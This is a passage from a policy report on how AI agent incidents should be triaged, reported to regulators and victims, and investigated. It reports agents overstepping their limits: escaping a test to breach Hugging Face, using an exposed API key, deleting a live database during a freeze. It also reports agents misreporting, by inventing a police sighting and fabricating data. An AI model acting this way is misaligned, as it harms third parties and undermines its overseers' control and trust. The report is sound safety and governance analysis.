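The false tip ranks last by the harm it did. But the agent had invented a sighting to complete a task, and chance determined which organisation received it. An agent with the same tendency could send a false accusation to a child-protection service or a false report of a gunman to the police. In 2017, a hoax call led police in Wichita, Kansas, to shoot and kill an innocent man. If the worst case is a death, the tip scores 3, the same as the break-in.

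Some readers will reasonably find this far-fetched, because few emergency services act on a web form alone. A more likely bad outcome is that detectives waste a week or question an innocent person. The team might rate that as major, which scores 3 if such tips are frequent and 2 otherwise. Either score is higher than the 1 the tip gets for actual harm.

A threshold based on harm can filter out early warnings. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the episode did not meet the harm threshold in the EU's legal definition of a serious incident. Yet a similar message board had been an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

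The opposite danger is that every report scores 3, which makes the ranking no more useful than an unsorted list. This can happen because it is easy to imagine a disaster involving any agent that can send messages or run code. A developer can limit the problem by basing the worst case on how customers actually use the model. If hospitals have connected the model to patient records, a wrongful deletion could plausibly injure someone. If no customer has given it access to anything similar, the team can rate the deletion lower and rescore it when that changes.

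Giving each report two ranks would also help, one for how quickly to respond and one for how deeply to investigate. The first would depend on the harm that is happening or about to happen, and the second on the harm the same tendency could cause elsewhere. The break-in would rank high on both. The discarded tip would need little immediate response beyond a call to the police, but it would deserve a thorough investigation. Hospitals already work roughly this way. The National Patient Safety Foundation tells them to make the situation safe immediately, whether or not a formal review follows.

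### Questions for agent triage

No existing method asks everything a triage team needs to know about an agent, but most of the questions already exist somewhere.

| Question | Where it comes from | Answer for the false police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still happening? | Computer security | Not in Anthropic's tests, after it cut off live internet access |
| Can it be undone? | Medicine and computer security | Yes, because nobody had acted on it |
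| How many deployments share the model? | Computer security | Many, because the model is on general sale |
| Was an attacker involved? | Computer security | No |
| Did the agent conceal anything? | AI safety research | It invented a sighting; the transcript would show whether it also misled its operator |
| Is the behaviour repeatable? | Software testing and medicine | Unknown until someone reruns the task many times |

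Whether an attacker was involved should decide who handles a report, not how high it ranks. If an attacker was involved, the security team needs to find out what else they reached. Otherwise, the people who train and test the model should lead. Similarly, the National Patient Safety Foundation wants hospitals to pass criminal or deliberately unsafe acts to other officials, so that safety reviews can concentrate on the system.

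Whether the damage can be undone should count for more than it does in CVSS. A deleted database with a good backup may take an afternoon to restore, while an email containing someone's medical history can't be taken back. SSVC reserves its worst category of public harm for irreversible effects, but CISA sets the threshold at events such as multiple deaths or the collapse of a financial system. Triage of agent reports would need a much lower threshold.

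The urgency of a report can depend on what the agents are used for as well as how many are deployed. CISA warns that a few devices can matter more than many if they perform an essential function. One ambulance dispatcher using a model may therefore be a more urgent concern than forty furniture shops using the same model.

A report should rank higher if the agent concealed what it did, even when the harm is small. If an agent has given a false account of its work once, the developer has to check its other accounts against the logs, and there are probably more cases than those already known.

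Repeatability means something different for an agent than for ordinary software. In SSVC, a flaw that works only occasionally can have its technical impact rated partial rather than total if an attacker can't make enough attempts to gain full control. With an agent, the problem has another chance to occur each time an ordinary customer uses it, so even a rare tendency can appear many times a day in a widely used model.

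Early reports will leave some of these questions unanswered. NVD assumes the worst about missing information and gives a flaw with no published details the maximum score of 10. This gives companies a reason to publish details, but it would also let empty or invented reports move ahead of better-supported ones. CISA tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which requires a reliable record of incidents that doesn't yet exist for agents. A workable compromise would be to assume the worst when the developer could check its logs and hasn't, and to ask outside reporters for more detail before ranking their reports.

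### Severity scales for AI incidents

In their October 2026 guide to control incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA told organisations to set up severity scoring for incidents and near-misses, but didn't provide a scale. They say severity may depend on what the agent did without instruction and how far it affected internal or external systems. They list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

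The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends sorting incidents by severity, blast radius (how far the damage could spread), regulatory exposure, and the effect on patients or customers. Under the framework, each company sets its own severity criteria in its playbooks, so two companies could rank the same event differently.

An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC describes a more definite scale. An assessor scores an incident from one to four for its effect on each of five things: the AI's functioning, data integrity, availability, reputation and the work of repair. These mostly measure damage to the organisation running the AI. A false tip that harmed only the police or an innocent suspect could score low on all five unless press coverage damaged the organisation's reputation.

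An official scale would let a regulator compare reports from different developers. It would be most useful if each score came with the answers behind it, as CVSS scores do. A developer could then see that a report ranked high because the agent lied, and a shop could look for events that nobody can undo.

### More reports than anyone can check

In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back its analysis of new entries in the vulnerability database because its staff could not keep up with the rising number of new flaws. By that September more than 18,000 entries were waiting, according to the security company VulnCheck. NIST had planned to clear the backlog by the end of that month, but it reported the following March that submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. Businesses that relied on NIST's scores to decide what to repair first had no scores for thousands of flaws.

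In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in other critical software. This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, but it relies on evidence of attacks. A similar rule for agents would give low priority to unprompted misbehaviour, which involves no attacker.

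Machine-written reports add to the load. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In mid-2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about a fifth of the security reports it received were AI-generated junk, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. A language model can write a convincing report in seconds, but a volunteer may need hours to show that it is wrong. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to remove the financial reason for sending junk. But researchers using AI tools had also found dozens of genuine bugs in curl, so rejecting every report written with AI would have been a mistake.

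Developers of agents have an advantage over Stenberg's volunteers. If a report identifies the session in which an agent misbehaved, a developer that hosts the model can often check automatically whether the session exists and whether the agent took the reported action. This check works only if the developer has the logs, but it would catch an invented report before it reached a person.

Genuine reports could still overwhelm the staff. The National Patient Safety Foundation cites estimates that near-misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they precede. For common types of near-miss, such as falls, it suggests that staff record each case on a short form and that a team review those cases together every three or six months. Suppose forty shops report that an agent searched for passwords after a tool failed. The developer could investigate one or two cases in depth, record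 the rest as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, and single out any case in which the agent used a password or hid what it had done.

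## Who must be told, how soon, and with what protection?

California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents to a government, and two more American states will follow in January 2027. But these laws cover very little of what agents have done so far.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). The main American reporting duties come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and another for high-risk systems (Article 73). The EU's Cyber Resilience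 Act, which covers security problems in products that contain software, is a useful comparison.

| Law and start date | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
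| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, January 2027 | Same as California | Same as New York | State emergency agency and Attorney General; 24-hour notice as in California | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
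| EU AI Act, Article 55, August 2025 | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, probably December 2027 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Nothing routinely |
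| EU Cyber Resilience Act, September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The maker must inform affected users |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists start dates of January 2027 for registration in Illinois and January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the law starts in January 2027, and the incident reporting section sets no later date, so reporting should start then too.

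The start date for Article 73 is less certain. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 if they are stand-alone and 2 August 2028 if they are built into regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when it described the provisional deal.

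The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer can sign it to help show that it complies with Article 55. It allows two days for a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

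The Cyber Resilience Act uses similar stages. The first warning can be very short, because a maker that has just learned of an attack rarely understands it. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident.

None of the AI duties would normally apply to the furniture shop. The state laws put the duty on whoever trained the model, and only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, but not ordinary refunds. In their memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, and that the law should take into account an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. The false police tip illustrates their point because it came from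 one of Anthropic's smaller models.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Any of four things qualifies:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
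- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

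OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and had evaded their developer's control. But the first three triggers don't apply, because nobody has reported an injury or losses anywhere near a billion dollars.

The fourth trigger comes closest to applying because it doesn't require any injury, but a lawyer could dispute each of its conditions. Escaping through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception. The trigger also excludes tests designed to bring out deception of this kind, and OpenAI's test was designed to bring out cyberattacks, but not attacks on OpenAI's own controls. Someone would also have to judge whether the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

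California officials said the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in any of the three states. California's first yearly summary may therefore contain almost nothing about the incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

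It is disputed whether EU law requires a breach like the one at Hugging Face to be reported. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta report an argument that the Hugging Face breach caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Because OpenAI has signed the code of practice, it has a stronger reason to report such a breach than the Act's definition alone provides.

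Another problem is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models in OpenAI's test was unreleased. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers probably weren't thinking of a closed test that ends up affecting the real world.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, whether or not it had to. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the office had judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The two accounts could both be right if Fischer and Presta meant preliminary questions, which the Commission can ask without opening a formal case.

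Neither of the other EU duties applied to the breach. OpenAI's test did not involve a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been in force. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties started two months after the breach. If the same breach happened today, the Act might require a report from JFrog, which made the package server that the agents exploited, but not from OpenAI. JFrog would first have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a "malicious actor", because the Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has exploited it.

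The deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If the breach had qualified under every law, and all the laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell New York and Illinois, 25 July to tell the AI Office under the code, and 4 August to tell California. It told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A lower reporting threshold would therefore have changed more than a shorter deadline, particularly if it had required a report when the agents took over the package server in early July.

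### What developers report without a legal duty

In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, which Gibson describes in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. It now prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

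The first six reports cover behaviour that no state law would require OpenAI to disclose. In one case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county searched public code repositories for an exposed API key (a credential for an online service) and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Another model had found the right answer to a question about lakes, but the instructions asked for a web citation, so it uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it.

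Other developers can use these reports to test their own models for the same behaviour. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish based on what researchers could learn from them. The owner of the exposed key would want to know about the exposure even if researchers learned nothing new from the case.

Developers also share some findings privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Because the agreement deals with national security and public safety, it might not cover a model that borrows an API key to look up earnings.

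The White House has demanded more. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa case by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force then appointed Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. A developer that wants government contracts may comply with the task force's demand anyway, but it has to guess what "immediately" means and which incidents to disclose.

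Federal guidance could become binding through state law. California's emergency office may accept a federal standard, including a guidance document, in place of its own reporting rules if the standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Congress could also legislate directly. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

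### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Require developers to report near-misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
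5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage frank, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first would probably change the most. The state laws already cover much of the second, since their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. But those laws would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it caused less harm than they require. New York could adopt part of the seventh without a new law, because its new office can require companies to provide more information after a critical safety incident.

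Reports of near-misses could overwhelm regulators, as incident reports did in England's health service. Requiring reports only for a short list of recognisable events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would limit the number, and staff could report other near-misses voluntarily.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper that predates all of the state laws, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents that the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public. Dixon and Frase argue that each route compensates for a weakness in the others. Voluntary reporting alone produces few reports because companies have little reason to file them. A mandatory system misses incidents that its designers didn't foresee, and members of the public may notice harm that a company doesn't know about. Dixon and Frase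 also suggest that a voluntary option could reduce companies' resistance to mandatory reporting.

Their evidence for mandatory reporting comes mostly from other industries. They cite findings that places with mandatory reporting had higher reporting rates, a better safety culture and fewer adverse events. But these are associations, and places with good safety cultures may be more willing to pass such laws.

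Dixon and Frase also warned that separate state laws would produce data nobody could combine, as in American healthcare. This has only partly happened with AI. The three state laws share a definition, but a developer may have to report the same incident to three states, and the states will publish their first summaries in three different years.

All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This resembles the third part of CSET's model, except that officials must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. If an agent cancelled a timber supplier's orders, the supplier would also struggle to show that its loss involved a catastrophic risk. A better public form would ask only what happened, when, and why the person suspects an AI agent.

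### Why a frank report is risky

According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert two weeks before the break-in. Another developer could learn more from that decision than from the details of the software flaw, but a lawyer for somebody harmed by the breach could use it to argue that OpenAI continued despite a warning.

Hoefer describes this conflict in general terms. A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. If lawyers removed it, other companies would learn that an incident had occurred but not how to prevent one.

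It is hard to know how much this fear suppresses reporting. OpenAI published the awkward fact anyway, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Fischer and Presta argue that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack somebody, because the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof of intent. If they are right, developers have less to fear from a frank report than their lawyers might suggest. But a victim could still sue for negligence, and Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue a company recklessly allowed the misconduct.

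Hiding an incident carries legal risks too. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A company caught hiding an incident may have to defend both the incident and the concealment.

### Safe harbour, privilege and anonymity

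Governments could encourage frank reports from companies in three main ways:

| Protection | What it does | What a victim can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Waives penalties, or even liability, for what a prompt and honest report reveals | Sue, if the waiver covers only government penalties | A careless company may escape punishment |
| Legal privilege | Keeps the report and its analysis out of court | Sue using logs and other original records | The victim may not be able to prove what the company knew |
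| Anonymised sharing | Removes names before passing on the lessons | Sue, if it recognises its own case | Readers may guess the developer |

The state laws provide only limited protection. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist can't get one from the state. The exemption alone doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. The yearly summaries are anonymous, but if one covers only one or two incidents, readers could easily match them to news stories.

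Employees have clearer protection in some respects. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported a smaller break-in might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Cybersecurity already has a stronger privilege. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps required reports, and documents created only to prepare them, out of court, but other records can still be used. CISA has not yet finished the rule that would make these reports compulsory, so nobody knows how well the protection works. Hospitals have a similar privilege for the analyses they send to patient safety organisations.

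*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, supports a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Combining these measures makes sense because a company that is protected in exchange for full reporting should lose that protection if it omits the most serious information.

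The obvious objection is that protection would hide negligence. Suppose a developer ignores three alerts, its agent cancels $30,000 of a timber supplier's deliveries, and the developer promptly files a perfect report. If the report gave it complete immunity, the supplier would bear the loss from the developer's carelessness. Other customers might never learn that the developer ignores alerts. The FDA's confidential summary reports similarly kept surgeons from learning about problems with medical devices for years.

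A state should limit the protection it offers. It could waive its own penalties for a prompt report, provided the developer had already told the victim and had not acted recklessly. It could also make the developer's analysis privileged but leave the logs open to the supplier. The supplier might still struggle to prove negligence without the analysis, so the developer should have to pay for direct losses even if the supplier can't prove fault. Developers would object to that cost, but they would get valuable legal protection in return.

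Anonymised sharing would work best in addition to notifying the victim, and should never replace it. A coordinator could tell every developer that "an agent searched public code for credentials after a data source failed" without naming the company.

### Telling the affected party first

The reporting duties in the three state laws do not require a developer to notify the person or organisation harmed by its agent. This is a serious omission, because those harmed can often act on very little information, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip. If an agent copies a company's customer data, the company may have its own legal duty to warn those customers, but it can't do so until it knows about the breach.

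After discovering that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

A better rule would set the order and allow every notice to be incomplete:

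| Who | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Within 24 hours of finding a credible link | Date and time, systems and accounts involved, whether the agent has stopped, and a person to call |
| Authorities | Within 72 hours | The same facts, plus the model involved and who else may be at risk |
| Public | Once the affected party has had time to secure its systems, and within 30 days | The behaviour, the precautions to take, and what the developer still doesn't know |

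These times are a judgement, but they aren't extreme. New York and Illinois will require notice to the state within 72 hours, and Dixon and Frase note that American banks must report cyber incidents to their regulators within 36 hours. The order of notification also matches the draft rules for SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, which put the affected organisation first.

Early notices will contain mistakes. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within two months, and a developer may alarm a company whose systems its agent never touched. But the first notice doesn't have to explain why the agent misbehaved. The developer can simply write, "Our agent appears to have logged in to your server at 14:10 on Tuesday." All three state laws let developers amend their reports, so an honest early mistake need not be a problem.

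The public notice shouldn't wait for a full explanation either. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's search, so if OpenAI had spent a month perfecting the announcement, Anthropic's victims would have waited longer too. A short notice can describe the behaviour without naming the victim or giving details that would help an attacker.

Some cases call for a different order. If an agent has endangered someone's life, the developer should call the emergency services first. If the developer can't find or reach the affected party, it should ask a national response team for help without waiting for the 72 hours to pass. If an agent has sent a harmful email to 50,000 strangers, a public warning may be the fastest way to reach them.

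## Who should investigate, and with what evidence?

A developer can tell a victim that its agent logged in to a server at 14:10 on Tuesday long before anyone knows why the agent did so. Finding the reason requires an investigation, and the people with the best access to the evidence often have the most to lose from the findings.

### How hospitals look for causes

In *The Wrong Patient* (2002), Mark Chassin and Elise Becher describe how an American hospital began an invasive heart procedure on a woman who had been mistaken for another patient with a similar surname. The woman said she knew nothing about the procedure and didn't want it, but staff went ahead. Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 errors, none of which could have caused the mix-up by itself.

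Hospitals use root-cause analysis to uncover such chains of errors. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends a team of four to six people that interviews the staff involved but doesn't include them. The team works out what happened in order, compares it with what should have happened, and asks what made each deviation more likely. If a nurse didn't check a patient's identity, the team has to explain why, for example because the ward had no fixed routine for checking. If the hospital only dismissed the nurse, the replacement could easily make the same mistake.

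The British psychologist James Reason called such weaknesses latent conditions, because they can go unnoticed for years until somebody's mistake combines with them to cause an accident. In the furniture shop, the administrator's password was a latent condition from the day somebody saved it in a shared folder, but it did no harm until the refund tool failed and the agent went looking.

Root-cause analysis has a mixed record. Peerally and colleagues argued in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017) that the name encourages teams to look for a single cause, and that hospitals tend to investigate alone even when other organisations contributed. In 2022 the NHS in England replaced a framework built around root-cause analysis of serious incidents with one that gives hospitals more choice about what to investigate and how.

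Investigating alone would be an even bigger problem with agents, because the shop can't examine the model's training and the developer may never learn about the shared folder.

### Investigators who can't punish anyone

An organisation's own review is usually the fastest, because its staff know the systems and can open the logs at once, but it can miss things. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the first search of its test records so that it could disclose incidents quickly, and that search missed the January break-in. Anthropic's staff found the break-in themselves after preparing files for METR led them to look again.

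The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It names a probable cause and recommends changes. The airline and the aircraft's maker usually join as "parties". They supply engineers to help gather the facts, but they can't send lawyers to represent them, and the board does the analysis itself. Federal law bars both sides in a lawsuit for damages from using the board's report, but they can use much of the factual evidence.

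England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which gained its legal powers in October 2023, studies risks to patients across the country without deciding who was to blame or who should pay. What people tell its investigators stays confidential, with narrow exceptions. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. Staff might then speak less freely to investigators, even if the confidentiality rules stayed the same.

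Both bodies keep blame out of their findings, partly because people who expect punishment say less. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, since a case may feel closed once somebody has identified the nurse who skipped a check. Courts and regulators can still hold people responsible through their own inquiries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites EU aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with a "just culture", in which employers don't punish honest mistakes but can still punish gross negligence.

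Unlike the agent, the people supervising it could lose their jobs. Investigators could probably learn more about why the on-call staff let OpenAI's test continue in June by asking them than by reading any log, provided the staff felt safe answering.

No country has given an equivalent body responsibility for AI agents. Dixon and Frase recommended an independent board in 2024 to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. There is a strong case for having an agency without such powers run investigations, because its staff will often need to ask whether the regulator's own rules contributed to the incident.

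### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods aviation investigators use for human error and sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three types.

*System factors* come from how people built the agent, including its training data, training methods, scaffolding, and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation). *Contextual factors* come from the particular job: an unclear task, a broken tool, too much access, or misleading information. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something relevant, understand it, choose a suitable action, or carry that action out properly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to label where the observable behaviour went wrong, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

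A cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, like the nurse's missed check. The other two types help explain why the error happened. When a cause fits two types, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that better helps identify a remedy.

The Replit deletion shows how this works. Afterwards the agent gave the explanation that it had seen empty results from a database query and panicked. An investigator could start with these possibilities:

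| Type | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding had no check to block destructive commands during a freeze | The scaffolding's code and its history of changes |
| System | Training had rewarded finishing tasks more than stopping to ask | Training records, and repeated runs of the same model |
| Contextual | The agent had permission to change the live database | Permission settings on the day |
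| Contextual | A query returned empty results and made the database look broken | Tool logs, and the state of the database before and after |
| Cognitive | The freeze instruction was no longer in the text that the model was processing | The model's complete input just before the deletion |
| Cognitive | The instruction was there, but the agent acted against it | The same input, plus the model's written reasoning |

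Replit's decision to separate development databases from live ones was sensible because it limits the damage whichever cognitive error occurred. But an investigator would still need to know which error it was. If the instruction had dropped out of the model's input, better scaffolding could restore it. If the agent had the instruction and ignored it, it might ignore other customers' instructions too.

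Outsiders can seldom determine why an agent misbehaved. Ezell and colleagues examined the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that let a crafted email extract private data. They couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what should go in an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

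| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without personal details | Every input and output of the model and the scaffolding, with times |
| System documentation | Exact model version, links to public documents and non-sensitive settings | Training methods, records of changes, and a way to run the same model again |
| Tool information | Each tool, its version and what it could do | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, and any errors |

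*Beyond Predictable Paths* concentrates on agents compromised by an attacker, but it says its description of the agent could also serve for incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It would add what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to whom, and what agents sent to each other. It also calls for reports to compare the autonomy an agent was designed to have with the autonomy it had at the time. For example, the shop's agent may need approval for refunds above £100, but if a tired employee approves every request without reading it, the agent effectively works without approval.

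These lists include little about the people harmed. The most useful addition in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) is to record how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can repair it, and whether those affected had any choice about using the system. Dixon and Frase also want reports to cover existing safeguards and the response to the incident. They would legally require reports of near-misses but keep reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event.

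A company that had to fill in all of this on the first day would probably give up. Dixon and Frase accept that some facts will emerge only after an investigation, and they suggest a shorter form for the public. The first report could therefore be brief, if the company preserves the evidence needed to complete it later.

### Logs that expire, and logs that reveal too much

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. A customer that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the record of such an incident by then. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Anthropic took longer than that to find its January break-in, which it discovered in August. *Beyond Predictable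 Paths* also warns that six months may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if something needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer when the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can make purchases.

Privacy limits how much evidence companies can keep. The shop's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and European law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines such an agreement with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring could catch some problems as they happen, but an investigator who arrived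 a month later would presumably have few records to examine.

Under American aviation law, investigators can listen to the whole cockpit recording after a crash but can't release it to the public. They publish only the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. An investigator of agents could use a similar compromise, reading the full log and publishing a few relevant lines without customers' names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that standardised reports use broad categories and no narrative text. That would protect privacy better, but another organisation couldn't tell from a category such as "excessive access" which permission to change.

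### When several companies hold the evidence

In most deployments, no single company has all the evidence. If the shop's agent cancels a timber supplier's deliveries, the shop has the instructions it gave the agent, the agent's permission settings and perhaps the scaffolding's logs. The developer knows how it trained the model and may have the model's inputs and outputs. It may also be the only one with the model's full reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary. The supplier has the login record.

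The shop or the developer could also delete its part of the records before learning that anyone needs it. As soon as the shop suspects a problem, it should therefore send the developer the session's identifier and ask the developer to preserve the records. A contract could require the developer to do this and specify who may read the records, because the shop might not want the developer to see its customers' messages, and the developer might not want the shop to see its model's reasoning.

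The supplier may not know who the developer is, but its own login record would be enough to start an inquiry if the shop or an outside body had a duty to follow it up.

### Asking the agent why it did it

A hospital team would interview the nurse. Investigators can question an agent too, and it will usually answer fluently, but its answer may not be an accurate account of why it acted. When Replit's agent said it had panicked, many news reports repeated the explanation.

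An agent's explanation of its own action is weak evidence. The model writes it afterwards from the text of the conversation, much as a stranger might after reading the log, and has no dependable record of the computation that led to the action. A person who had deleted a database might write "I panicked", so a model trained on human writing could produce the same words whatever caused the deletion.

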